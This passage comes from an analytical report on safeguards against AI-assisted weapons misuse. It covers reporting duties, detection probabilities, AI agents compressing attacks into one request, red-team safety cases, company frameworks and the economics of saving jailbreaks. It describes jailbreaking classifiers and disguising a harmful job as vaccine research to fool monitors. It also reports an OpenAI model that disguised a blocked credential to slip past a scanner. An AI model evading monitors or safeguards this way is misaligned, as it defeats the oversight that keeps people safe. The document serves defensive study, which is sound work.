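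Banks' suspicious activity reports involve more judgment. An American bank must generally file one within 30 days of first detecting signs of a possible crime involving more than a certain amount of money, or within 60 days if it can't identify a suspect. It must also telephone law enforcement about matters that need immediate attention. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects the bank from being sued for filing it.

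The secrecy rule would suit weapons cases, where a suspect who learns of an investigation can hide the evidence, but the ordinary deadline would be too long. In the 60-day example, if a company took 30 days to report the flag raised on day 12, the police would not finish their work until day 72, which is 12 days after the attacker finished.

Banks also have more reason to report too much than too little, since a missing report can bring a penalty and an unnecessary one costs them little. They file over four million reports a year. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks and has an interest in showing the rules are wasteful, surveyed its members and found that a median of about 4% of their reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. A report that brings no immediate response can still help an investigation years later, but that would be too late to stop someone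 close to finishing a weapon.

### For and against a duty to report

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Global News reported Eby's view that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". A company that refers a user may lose customers who value privacy, and it usually faces no consequences for not referring someone harmless. A common legal threshold would put every company in the same position. It would also settle disputes like the one at OpenAI, where, according to the Wall Street Journal, some staff wanted to refer more users and the legal team argued for users' privacy.

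Reporting to a shared clearing house has another advantage in weapons cases. An attacker who uses three companies' models leaves each company with only part of the evidence. If all three reported to the same clearing house, it could combine three cases that each looked weak, which cross-session detection within one company can't do.

The Canadian law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes a broad duty to report users to the police. He argues that it would push companies to watch their users more closely, and that low thresholds would expose innocent people to police investigations. He also expects the duty to spread to email, text messages and stored documents, until it covered almost everything people write. He would instead make companies disclose their standards for escalating a case and publish yearly totals of their reports to authorities. If those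 standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

Weak reports would also slow the response to strong ones. Bruno warns that a duty to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police. Suppose a unit can investigate 100 cases a month but receives 300 a month under a new law. After three months it has a backlog of 600, so a new report waits six months. In the 60-day example, no flag would then be early enough, and the duty would have made the public less safe. Investigators could avoid this by taking the worst cases first, but only if the reports contained enough information to identify them.

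Some users would leave if they feared being reported. An attacker can switch to an openly available model, which makes the public safer only if that model is much less useful. Harmless users might also leave or censor themselves, including people who describe violent thoughts to a chatbot because they want to stop having them.

A duty to report could also discourage monitoring, because a company that must report only what it notices can reduce its legal exposure by monitoring less. Lawmakers could require companies to search, but American courts might then treat the companies as government agents, and prosecutors could lose evidence that companies had gathered without a warrant.

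Most of these objections are weaker against a narrow duty that covers only credible attempts to make mass-casualty weapons. Such a duty would produce far fewer reports, and they could go to specialists. The FBI already has weapons of mass destruction coordinators in its field offices, and American guidance tells companies that sell synthetic DNA to contact one about suspicious orders. AI companies could contact them too. The objection about open models would remain, and so would the difficulty of telling an attacker from a careless biologist.

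Public totals of referrals would be more useful if they included times, because outsiders can't tell from a count of 200 referrals whether any came early enough. If a company published how long its cases took from the first flag to a referral, and the police published how long they took to respond, outsiders could estimate how early an alarm has to come.

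## When an AI agent does the whole job at once

Greenblatt's case for tolerating missed queries depends on the attacker having to return repeatedly. An attempt takes a hundred or more questions over several weeks, and each question gives the monitors another chance to detect it. AI agents could reduce both the number of questions and the time. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a long series of steps after a single instruction. It can search the scientific literature, write and run programs, check its results and return a finished document. An attacker who got a complete plan this way would send one request, and the job might take only an afternoon.

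### What the formula should count

When people used AI models only by chatting, the numbers of user instructions, model steps and conversations tended to rise together, along with the time elapsed. With agents, any one of them can rise without the others, as these invented figures show.

| | Attempt by chatting | Attempt with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the user | 100 | 1 |
| Steps by the model | 100 | 400 |
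| Conversations | 20 | 1 |
| Time from first instruction to last answer | 60 days | 4 hours |

Greenblatt's formula gives the chance of catching an attempt as 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, where *q* is the chance of detection at each check. For an agent, *n* should count the checks that take place before the user has what they need, and each check must have an independent chance of detecting the attempt. A step that no monitor reads doesn't count, and a step that the monitor misses for the same reason as the previous one adds very little. Counting all the instructions or all the steps therefore gives the wrong answer. If *q* is 5%, the formula puts the chance of catching the user at 5% when *n* is the one instruction they gave, and at almost 100% when *n* is the number of steps the agent took.

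A service that examines only the instruction and the finished document therefore has at most two checks, however many steps the agent takes. Each check would have to catch 90% of harmful jobs to keep the escape rate at 1%. If the attempt were instead made through 100 separate queries, a 4.5% chance of catching each one would be enough.

The number of conversations matters because the company has to link them. An agent that does the whole job in one session on one account helps the company, because there is nothing to link. An attacker who split the job among several accounts would lose the simplicity of a single session, but the company would again have to recognise that one person was behind them all.

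The longer an attempt takes, the more time the company has to disrupt it. Over several weeks, experts can work through their queue, and the company can discover new jailbreaks and retrain its classifiers. Suppose the company has a 10% chance each week of finding and fixing the jailbreak an attacker relies on. The chance that the jailbreak stops working is then 57% over eight weeks, but about 0.25% over four hours.

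### Could a few answers be enough?

Greenblatt considered a version of this problem in 2024, conceding in a footnote that 1 to 30 queries might be dangerous if a model occasionally gave extremely good answers. It might supply a high-level idea that the attacker would never have had, or point to the ideal source as a much better search engine would. He thinks this probably wouldn't help much with bioterrorism, because he doubts that a model could answer such a broad and difficult question without a lot of back-and-forth, but he accepts that this might be a crux.

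Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, wrote in a comment that he expected models to become better than human experts in some fields that matter for weapons, and that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already seemed to be. With such a model, even a very broad request might produce significant progress at the first attempt, so a handful of missed queries could be dangerous. Better models would also attract better attackers, because a government has little reason to break into a model unless it outperforms the experts the government can hire.

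Gleave still wanted companies to adopt Greenblatt's measures in the near term. He thought that in the long run they would need more principled security or have to refrain from training such dangerous models.

Greenblatt replied that this seemed right, but that it might happen only after AI had transformed the world and made human labour obsolete. Humans might not have to solve the problem themselves by then. The main exception he could imagine was a specialised system that did most of the work of designing drugs, viruses or proteins from start to finish. A company could take extra precautions with such a system, such as having a person screen every request, but he still found the prospect "pretty scary overall".

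AI models already beat experts at some narrow biology tasks, though human labour is far from obsolete in 2026. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a benchmark on which every agent tested beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for laboratory robots. In three laboratory trials, a robot following a model's instructions assembled the DNA correctly.

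Greenblatt's exception also looks less narrow than it did. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, general-purpose agents can increasingly do some biological design work on their own, which lets more people use specialised biology models. Someone screening every request to one specialised model would not see what a general agent did with another.

But skill at narrow tasks isn't enough to complete a whole project. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five leading agents on 20 tasks from drug discovery and genomics. In each task, the agent received the records that a real laboratory had when it was deciding what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for matching the laboratory's actual decision. If agents often choose the wrong next experiment even when they have the previous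 results, a plan written before any experiment will probably need several corrections. The test is small, each agent had one try at each task, and a laboratory's own decision may not be the only good one.

One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had knowledge they had failed to use. An expert can supply such hints but a novice usually can't, so experts would probably need the fewest queries. GovAI likewise expects agents to let experts test and refine far more designs than before.

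METR also estimates how long a task an agent can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. These estimates help to judge how much of an attempt might fit into one instruction, but they don't show how long a monitor has to react, because an agent might finish a week of human work in an hour. They also come mostly from software tasks, where it is often quick to test whether the result works, whereas a novice might not discover an agent's failure until an experiment went wrong.

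On this evidence, Gleave's worry already applies to some trained biologists, while Greenblatt's assumption of many queries is still plausible for novices. Gleave's prediction about better attackers also has some support. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases worked at established institutions, some of them linked to governments. They or their suppliers went to considerable trouble to access Claude from countries where it isn't available.

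### A grant application in an hour

In one of those cases, a customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind smallpox and mpox. Anthropic reports that the job took about an hour. Claude helped with everything from the central hypothesis to the experimental design, doses, statistics and contingency plans.

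The applicants worked at a state-associated laboratory for infectious diseases. They wanted to identify viral genes that shut down one of the body's defences, and to confirm that removing such a gene made the virus less harmful to mice. That knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the gene's effect.

An hour is too short for any safeguard that depends on people. If an expert took three days to reach a flagged query, as in the earlier example, a customer who finished in an hour would already have had the whole document for nearly three days. The bird flu researcher sent messages over weeks, which gave people far more time to notice.

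Still, a grant application only asks for money to begin work that may take years, and these applicants already had access to high-containment facilities.

Anthropic's classifiers allowed the work because it was dual-use research with the explicit aim of weakening the virus, not because it was done quickly. They would probably have allowed the same questions spread over a month. Anthropic gives the elapsed time but not the number of instructions, which may have been in the dozens, so the case doesn't show that one instruction was enough.

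An AI agent can carry out most of a cyberattack, whereas a biological attacker still has to work in a laboratory. Anthropic describes a theft by a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters crime group, in which agents did nearly all the work. The thief collected login tokens for the cloud accounts of more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

### Watching a job while it runs

An agent leaves a long record even when its job is short. A monitor can read the instruction, searches, programs and intermediate results, and may see a purpose that no single query would reveal. It can also stop the job before the agent finishes.

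OpenAI built a monitor of this kind after one of its own models sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was used internally and could work alone for very long periods. In one case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and carried on. Each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

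OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The company then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It did not publish a detection rate.

OpenAI designed this monitor to catch a model doing things its user didn't want. When the monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can let the work continue. In a weapons case the user is the attacker, so the alert would have to go to the company. The attacker would also write the instruction that frames everything the monitor reads afterwards.

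Suppose a monitor reviews the four-hour job ten times, the last time just before the agent delivers its result. If each review has an independent 30% chance of recognising the job as dangerous, the monitor has a 97% chance of stopping it, and about half of such jobs end by the second review. When a job is stopped, the attacker keeps all the work done so far if the agent has been saving files to the attacker's own computer, but gets nothing if the service holds the result until the end.

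Agents also make slow checks more practical. Someone chatting expects a reply within seconds, but someone who has waited four hours for an agent might accept another 20 minutes while a larger model (or, for a few jobs, a human expert) reviews the result. The service could then use its best monitors to block answers as well as to detect malicious users.

But one disguise may hide the whole job. If an attacker's opening instruction passes the work off as vaccine research, each later step may look like vaccine research to the monitor too. If the disguise has a 30% chance of working throughout, the chance of stopping the job falls from 97% to 68%. Doubling the number of reviews would raise it only to 70%, because the extra reviews would make the same mistake. Independent checks would help more, such as a monitor that reads only the finished document, without the user's explanation.

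More steps also cause more false alarms. If a monitor judged each of 400 steps separately and flagged 0.1% of harmless steps, it would interrupt about a third of legitimate jobs. This is a reason to judge the job as a whole, although a monitor can miss suspicious parts of a long record, as the tests of cross-session monitors showed.

### The laboratory work that remains

An attacker with a complete plan must still obtain materials and carry out experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much AI helps novices with that work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer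 of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference was statistically significant in the full sample. On the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

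The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculated that, with so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. People with models also tended to get further before failing. But the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and nobody had to combine the tasks into one process.

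An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave simpler work with bacteria to employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. It had only ten participants, too few to settle whether AI helps novices. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models.

A new analysis of Hong and colleagues' data suggests that such a trial might find a larger effect. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The original study counted 56 people with AI models as having chosen the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) went on to succeed. Only 29 had used the right materials and method in their final attempt, and measured against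 those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%. A lack of hands-on skill may therefore explain less of the novices' failure than the original result suggests.

Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, but they can't show that the people with bad advice would have succeeded with good advice, since some might have failed at the bench anyway. Choosing the materials was a computer task, though, and AI helps novices much more with those than with hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of computer tasks. Chan and colleagues report that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate. An agent that did the computer work correctly would remove one cause of failure, but the hands-on work would remain.

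People doing laboratory work also return to the model repeatedly. In the trial, participants with AI models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each in total. Even that many prompts may not provide Greenblatt's many chances of detection, because a question about why cells are dying looks much the same from an attacker as from a student. If a monitor flags both at the same rate, 850 such questions don't help identify who is dangerous. People who used the models more also did no better at growing cells, so an attacker might manage with far fewer questions.

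Automation doesn't necessarily make the physical phase short either. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments and an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks carried out more than 36,000 of them. People set the goal and the limits, and it took six rounds over six months to cut the cost of making a harmless protein by 40%. If an attacker had to return to an AI service after each of six rounds, with an independent 30% chance of detection each time, the service would have an 88% chance of detecting them at least once. Faster robots would shorten the wait between rounds but wouldn't reduce the number of returns.

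Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a real case of a weapons group returning to an AI for help. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets ran several copies of Claude at once to write software, do research and check code. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. By the time the company banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that don't need Claude. So an agent's work can reduce how often an attacker has to come back, even when the first physical test fails.

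### The 60-day attempt with all the advice in one afternoon

In the earlier 60-day example, the attacker spread 100 queries evenly, and the company and the police together needed 35 days to respond. The chance of a timely flag was therefore 88%.

Suppose an agent delivers all the advice on the first afternoon, and the attacker spends the remaining time in the laboratory without using the service again. A flag that afternoon would lead to police action on day 36, with 24 days to spare. Detection would come earlier than before, but if the monitors missed the job, they would have no later queries to flag.

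| Chance of catching the job on day 1 | Day the weapon is finished | Chance that police act in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 5% |
| 68% | 60 | 68% |
| 97% | 60 | 97% |
| 97% | 30 | 0% |

The table assumes that the company refers every attacker it catches and that the police always need 30 days after the company's five-day review. In the last row, better advice has halved the time in the laboratory, so even detection on the first day comes too late. Aum Shinrikyo spent years on its laboratory work, but it had no AI model to help with its mistakes.

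Searching stored records again can restore some of the lost chances. If the company searched its logs every week with improved monitors, and each search had an independent 20% chance of finding the job, the searches on days 8, 15 and 22 would be early enough for the police to act. Together they would raise the chance in the first row from 5% to 51%. A search on day 29 would be too late.

A ban would achieve much less than before, because an attacker with a complete plan may not need another source of advice.

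The service therefore has to rely mainly on blocking. Suppose the aim is still that no more than 1 in 10,000 attackers get all the help they need without being stopped. If later detection and the police would stop half of those who get a complete plan, the service can let through at most 2 in 10,000 harmful jobs. If an attempt instead took 100 queries, the service could miss about 91% of them and still meet the 1 in 10,000 limit. If an attacker could submit the whole job ten times before being banned, the service could let through only about 2 in 100,000 submissions, so banning people quickly after a block would still matter.

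No published test comes close to showing that a classifier is this reliable against determined attackers. A company can instead restrict who may start such a job. In two cases, researchers used Claude to work on toxins and venoms, largely unhindered by its classifiers. Anthropic afterwards concluded that "trusted user programs" were the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Vetting under such a programme happens before the agent starts, so it can take days without giving an attacker any time to use the agent.

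## Choosing a tolerable failure rate and checking that it is met

Vetting keeps some attackers out, but a company still has to decide how much failure it will tolerate from its safeguards as a whole, and then gather evidence that it is staying within that limit. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could do both in an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

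### A threshold and a red team

The fictional developer in the paper first chooses a risk threshold, *T*, which is the most harm it will accept from misuse of its AI assistant. It might express *T* as expected deaths or financial damage per year. In the rest of the safety case, the developer argues that the assistant adds less harm than *T*.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers what a novice would need to ask. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from an assistant without safeguards). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

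These curves understate the danger if the red team is less skilled or less motivated than real attackers. Clymer and colleagues would therefore pay contractors a bonus for beating the safeguards, drop those who do much worse than the others, and give none of them shares in the company. Members of the public could also compete for bounties. Red-teamers could take the requests in any order, search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets.

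Bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when the service would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. Another team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods the team can't use. If replacing an account takes five days and a red-teamer would have lost four accounts, the developer adds 20 days to that person's curve.

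### From delay to risk

The combined curves give *E*(*r*), the time an attacker must spend evading safeguards to get *r* requests fulfilled. The developer still has to work out how many attackers would give up before spending that long. The paper's uplift model combines *E*(*r*) with experts' estimates of how many novices try each year, how long they persist, how their chance of success grows with time, and how much damage a successful attempt does.

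Suppose an attacker with an unguarded assistant makes *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r* ÷ *Q* days. With safeguards, the same requests take *E*(*r*) longer. The model assumes that the attacker's chance of success at that later point is the same as it would have been at the earlier one:

p_post(*r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*)) = p_pre(*r* ÷ *Q*)

Here p_pre is the chance of success with an unguarded assistant after a given time, and p_post is the chance with a guarded one. For example, 100 requests at 10 a day take 10 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards for all 100 takes another 40 days, the attacker's chance of success on day 50 is what it would have been on day 10 with an unguarded assistant.

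One attacker might spend 30 of those 40 days finding a universal jailbreak and then a tenth of a day on each of 100 requests. Another might have to find a new trick for every request, at 0.4 days each. Someone who needs only one answer would wait about 30 days in the first case and less than half a day in the second, so the developer needs the whole curve.

The expected harm per year is the number of attempts multiplied by the damage per success and the average chance of success. The uplift is the harm with the guarded assistant minus the harm if the developer had released no assistant.

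In an invented example, ten novices try each year and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. Without the assistant, 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Anyone who gets all 100 answers has a 2% chance of success. Every novice persists for at least 10 days, but only one in ten persists for 50. Those who give up earlier do no better than they would without the assistant.

| Scenario | Average chance of success | Expected deaths a year |
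|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 10 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 200 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.29% | 29 |

The safeguards cut the uplift from 190 deaths a year to 19. A developer with a threshold of 20 could release the assistant, but one with a threshold of 10 would have to make evading them slow enough that only about one novice in 20 persisted.

The paper's second equation, which gives the harm with no assistant, contains a misprint. It uses p_pre where the paper's definitions require p_none, the chance of success with no assistant. In this example, the printed equation would put that harm at 200 deaths a year instead of 10, and the uplift at minus 171, which would wrongly imply that releasing the assistant saves lives.

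The corrected model treats a ban only as lost time and omits the possibility that a police referral ends the attempt, so it overstates the risk if the police act in time. But it understates the risk if attackers need fewer or easier requests than the experts listed.

### A month to respond

New jailbreaks can appear after release, so the developer keeps testing and acts before the estimated risk exceeds *T*. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer can fix its safeguards or restrict access within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated many deployments in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless.

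In their example, the risk rose quickly after the jailbreak appeared but took three months to pass the threshold. If the response takes one month, the developer has about two months to notice the problem.

The three-month figure depends on the settings chosen for the example, and the paper calls the one-month response time arbitrary. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. A widely reported jailbreak could attract more people, and the risk would then pass the threshold sooner.

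Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. They also leave open the question of threats that develop within days. An attacker who gets everything they need from an AI agent in one afternoon raises both problems.

The paper covers only novices with less than $30,000. The developer has to show separately that the assistant adds no significant risk through anyone else. That would be difficult because Anthropic's biology cases include working scientists.

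*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) helped to write, describes relying on safeguards as one way among several to limit risk. A developer could instead argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards, but leading companies no longer claim this about biology. Another option is to make society more resilient to attacks. In the uplift model, that would reduce either the damage from each successful attack or the chance that an attack succeeds, but it would not change the time needed to evade safeguards.

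### Anthropic's 2025 standard

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had to show that its protections met its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model for CBRN weapons. The company declined to turn this into a number, because nobody has real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks from which to calculate one. Instead, it set out to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It considered and rejected reading the standard as requiring 100% effective safeguards.

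Much of its evidence concerned how long jailbreaks take to find. The four people who answered all eight questions in its public challenge each needed at least 33 hours. After answering seven, they still needed at least three more hours for the last, so their methods were not fully universal. In an automated test, the classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions.

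Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers in the public challenge were larger than the ones it planned to use, and that it had allowed them more false positives. It also cautioned that attackers might need answers that are easier to extract than the ones in the tests.

It relied heavily on quick repairs. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. A jailbreak that exposed a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix.

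Anthropic concluded that it had met the standard. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10–20% of days, and it expected that these jailbreaks would usually make the model's answers worse. It admitted that its protection was weaker against attackers who need little guidance.

One day in five is less reassuring when applied to the earlier example. An attacker who makes 10 requests a day, and only on days when a public jailbreak works, would finish 100 requests in about 50 days, the same delay as in the illustration of the uplift model. At one day in ten, it would take about 100 days. Someone who wanted a single long job from an agent would wait only five to ten days on average, because one day with a working jailbreak would be enough.

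### What the current frameworks limit

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those of 2025 for models that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products. The argument should include a strong case that nobody can reliably and sustainably get around the safeguards with jailbreaks.

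For models that could replace the world's leading weapons specialists, the recommendation also covers teams with millions of dollars. Anthropic itself expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons but gives no guarantee, because attackers adapt.

Anthropic (2026) says the risk reports it introduced in February quantify risk across its deployed models, but the policy doesn't say how large an increase in risk would be significant, so readers have no limit to compare them with. The rating of the model it released in September, "low but not negligible", could describe an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

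OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. For example, it may try to show that monitoring would catch malicious users before they had done an unacceptable amount of harm, even if the model had helped them. Greenblatt makes a similar argument. A group of OpenAI's leaders judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's top management makes the final decision.

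In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting this framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model behind the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, covers smaller disasters. It applies to risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI considers how large and how likely the remaining harm is after safeguards, adds a safety margin, and records why it finds the risk acceptable. The framework doesn't set a maximum probability for that harm.

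According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since introduced its own safety cases, among other new processes. It also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Most of the post is about models that might act against instructions, a risk that requires different evidence from misuse by customers.

Anthropic also published a draft scale in 2026 for rating the severity of individual jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale covers only cyberattacks. A jailbreak gets points for how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is rated 0 whatever its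 other scores.

Reviewers can raise the rating above the sum but can't lower it below that. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous result. A version for biology would need this rule, because a jailbreak that worked on only one question would score low for breadth even if the answer was the last piece of information an expert needed.

| Source | What it limits or rates | How it states the limit |
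|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Total added risk | Expected harm below *T* |
| Anthropic, 2025 report | Mainly universal jailbreaks | "Significant obstacles"; public jailbreaks expected on at most one day in five to ten |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | Added risk and reliable jailbreaks | No "significantly" greater chance of catastrophe |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Remaining risk, with a test for each safeguard | Risk "sufficiently" minimised |
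| OpenAI, governance framework | Remaining risk | "Acceptable levels", with a safety margin |
| Anthropic, draft scale | Severity of one jailbreak | Rating from 0 to 4, with no limit on how many |

None of these documents requires a near-zero miss rate per query. OpenAI's thresholds for individual safeguards could include a miss rate, but OpenAI judges its safeguards overall by the risk that remains. So the companies already accept that some harmful queries will get through. Only Clymer and colleagues would require a developer to state how much expected harm it accepts, and they let the developer choose the figure.

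### Outside criticism of the evidence

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* assessed what four developers had published by about August 2025. It found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had outlined reasonable plans and given decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, though neither had made a complete and valid safety case. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI said it used "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

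xAI also reported that its model answered at most 1% of harmful requests even without the filters. The post calls xAI's claims dubious, because the model didn't refuse direct requests about making sarin. Its author allows that xAI may have deliberately built narrow safeguards that work well on what they cover. Outsiders couldn't tell, because nobody had published an independent assessment.

The post also questioned whether companies always kept their safeguards on, and an eleven-month gap in coverage of Anthropic's contractor chats later showed that this was a fair concern. In its 2025 report, Anthropic had said it would treat any period when its output classifiers were down and harmful queries got answers as somewhat worse than the release of a universal jailbreak. It expected such periods to be rare. The gap began in the month the report came out. Red-teaming would not have revealed it,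 because red-teamers test the classifiers where they are running.

This criticism predates the models of 2026, and both leading companies have published more since. Its author also considers misuse through a company's own service a smaller problem than the theft of a model or a model that pursues its own goals. A thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards, and the miss rate would no longer matter.

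### Why waiting can't confirm a near-zero rate

A company might cite years without a successful attempt as evidence that its safeguards work. If *n* independent attempts have all failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than 5%. The formula comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for the success rate *p*, and is accurate when *n* is large.

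| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Time needed at ten attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 year |
| 100 | 3% | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 100 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3,000 years |

The last row shows the escape rate of 1 in 10,000 from the earlier illustration. A company that replaced its model every six months would see only about five attempts on each model. If all five failed, the upper bound would still be 45%.

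Even this is optimistic, because the company would have to know about every attempt. If an attacker escapes detection and then fails in the laboratory, the company's records look the same as if nobody had tried. If the company could observe only actual attacks, it would need about 30,000 years without one to confirm a rate of no more than one attack in 10,000 years. Aircraft and reactor engineers can't wait that long to check their targets either, so they calculate the risk partly from component failures they can measure.

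Red teams can supply more attempts, but not nearly enough to establish a very low failure rate. If each attempt takes 50 hours, 300 attempts without a safeguard failure would take 15,000 hours and lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take 1.5 million hours, or about 750 people working full time for a year. They would also have to work independently, and the safeguards would have to stay the same throughout.

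Anthropic's tests show that early success against attackers may not last. Its 405 invited red-teamers worked for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. If every 50 hours counted as one independent attempt, that would be about 60 failed attempts, which puts an upper bound of 5% on the success rate per attempt. Four people then succeeded in a later public challenge. The two tests used different versions of the classifiers and different criteria for success, but the challenge's larger and more varied group of attackers may also have found weaknesses that the first group missed.

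### Attackers who wait

The bound assumes that future attackers will resemble past ones. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post with a simple mathematical model, gives a reason to doubt this. A jailbreak is easier for the company to discover and fix once it has been used, so an attacker who finds a good one may save it for a more capable model.

In the model, a saved jailbreak has an even chance of still working after a period *h*, its half-life. Its value rises by a fixed amount each time AI capabilities double, which takes a period *d*. Waiting for *t* months therefore gives an expected value of:

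(1 + *t* ÷ *d*) × 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*)

This is greatest when *t* is about 1.44 × *h* − *d*. If that is negative, the attacker does best by using the jailbreak at once. The post sets *d* at 4.3 months, based on METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete. With that value, a jailbreak with a half-life of six months is worth saving for about four months, and one with a half-life of a year for about 13. If the half-life is under three months, the attacker gains nothing by waiting.

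The post offers no evidence that anyone is saving jailbreaks, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are. The post's model also fits a thief better than a terrorist. A thief has a reason to keep waiting because each improvement in AI can bring in more money, whereas someone planning one biological attack might wait only until an AI model is good enough. They might attack soon after a much stronger model is released, when the company's good record would come almost entirely from weaker ones.

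Bounties reduce the reward for saving a jailbreak to use later, because the more people look for jailbreaks and report them, the sooner someone else will find the same one. In the model, if a company brought the half-life of jailbreaks below three months, attackers would use theirs early, when the AI could help them less.

Bounties work only if they pay enough. In May 2025 Anthropic's top reward was $26,000, or $520 an hour for 50 hours of work, and the company planned to watch for signs that jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere. The current maximum of $45,000 is more than the novice's entire budget in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, but a government or a successful criminal group could offer more.

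### Measuring what happens more often

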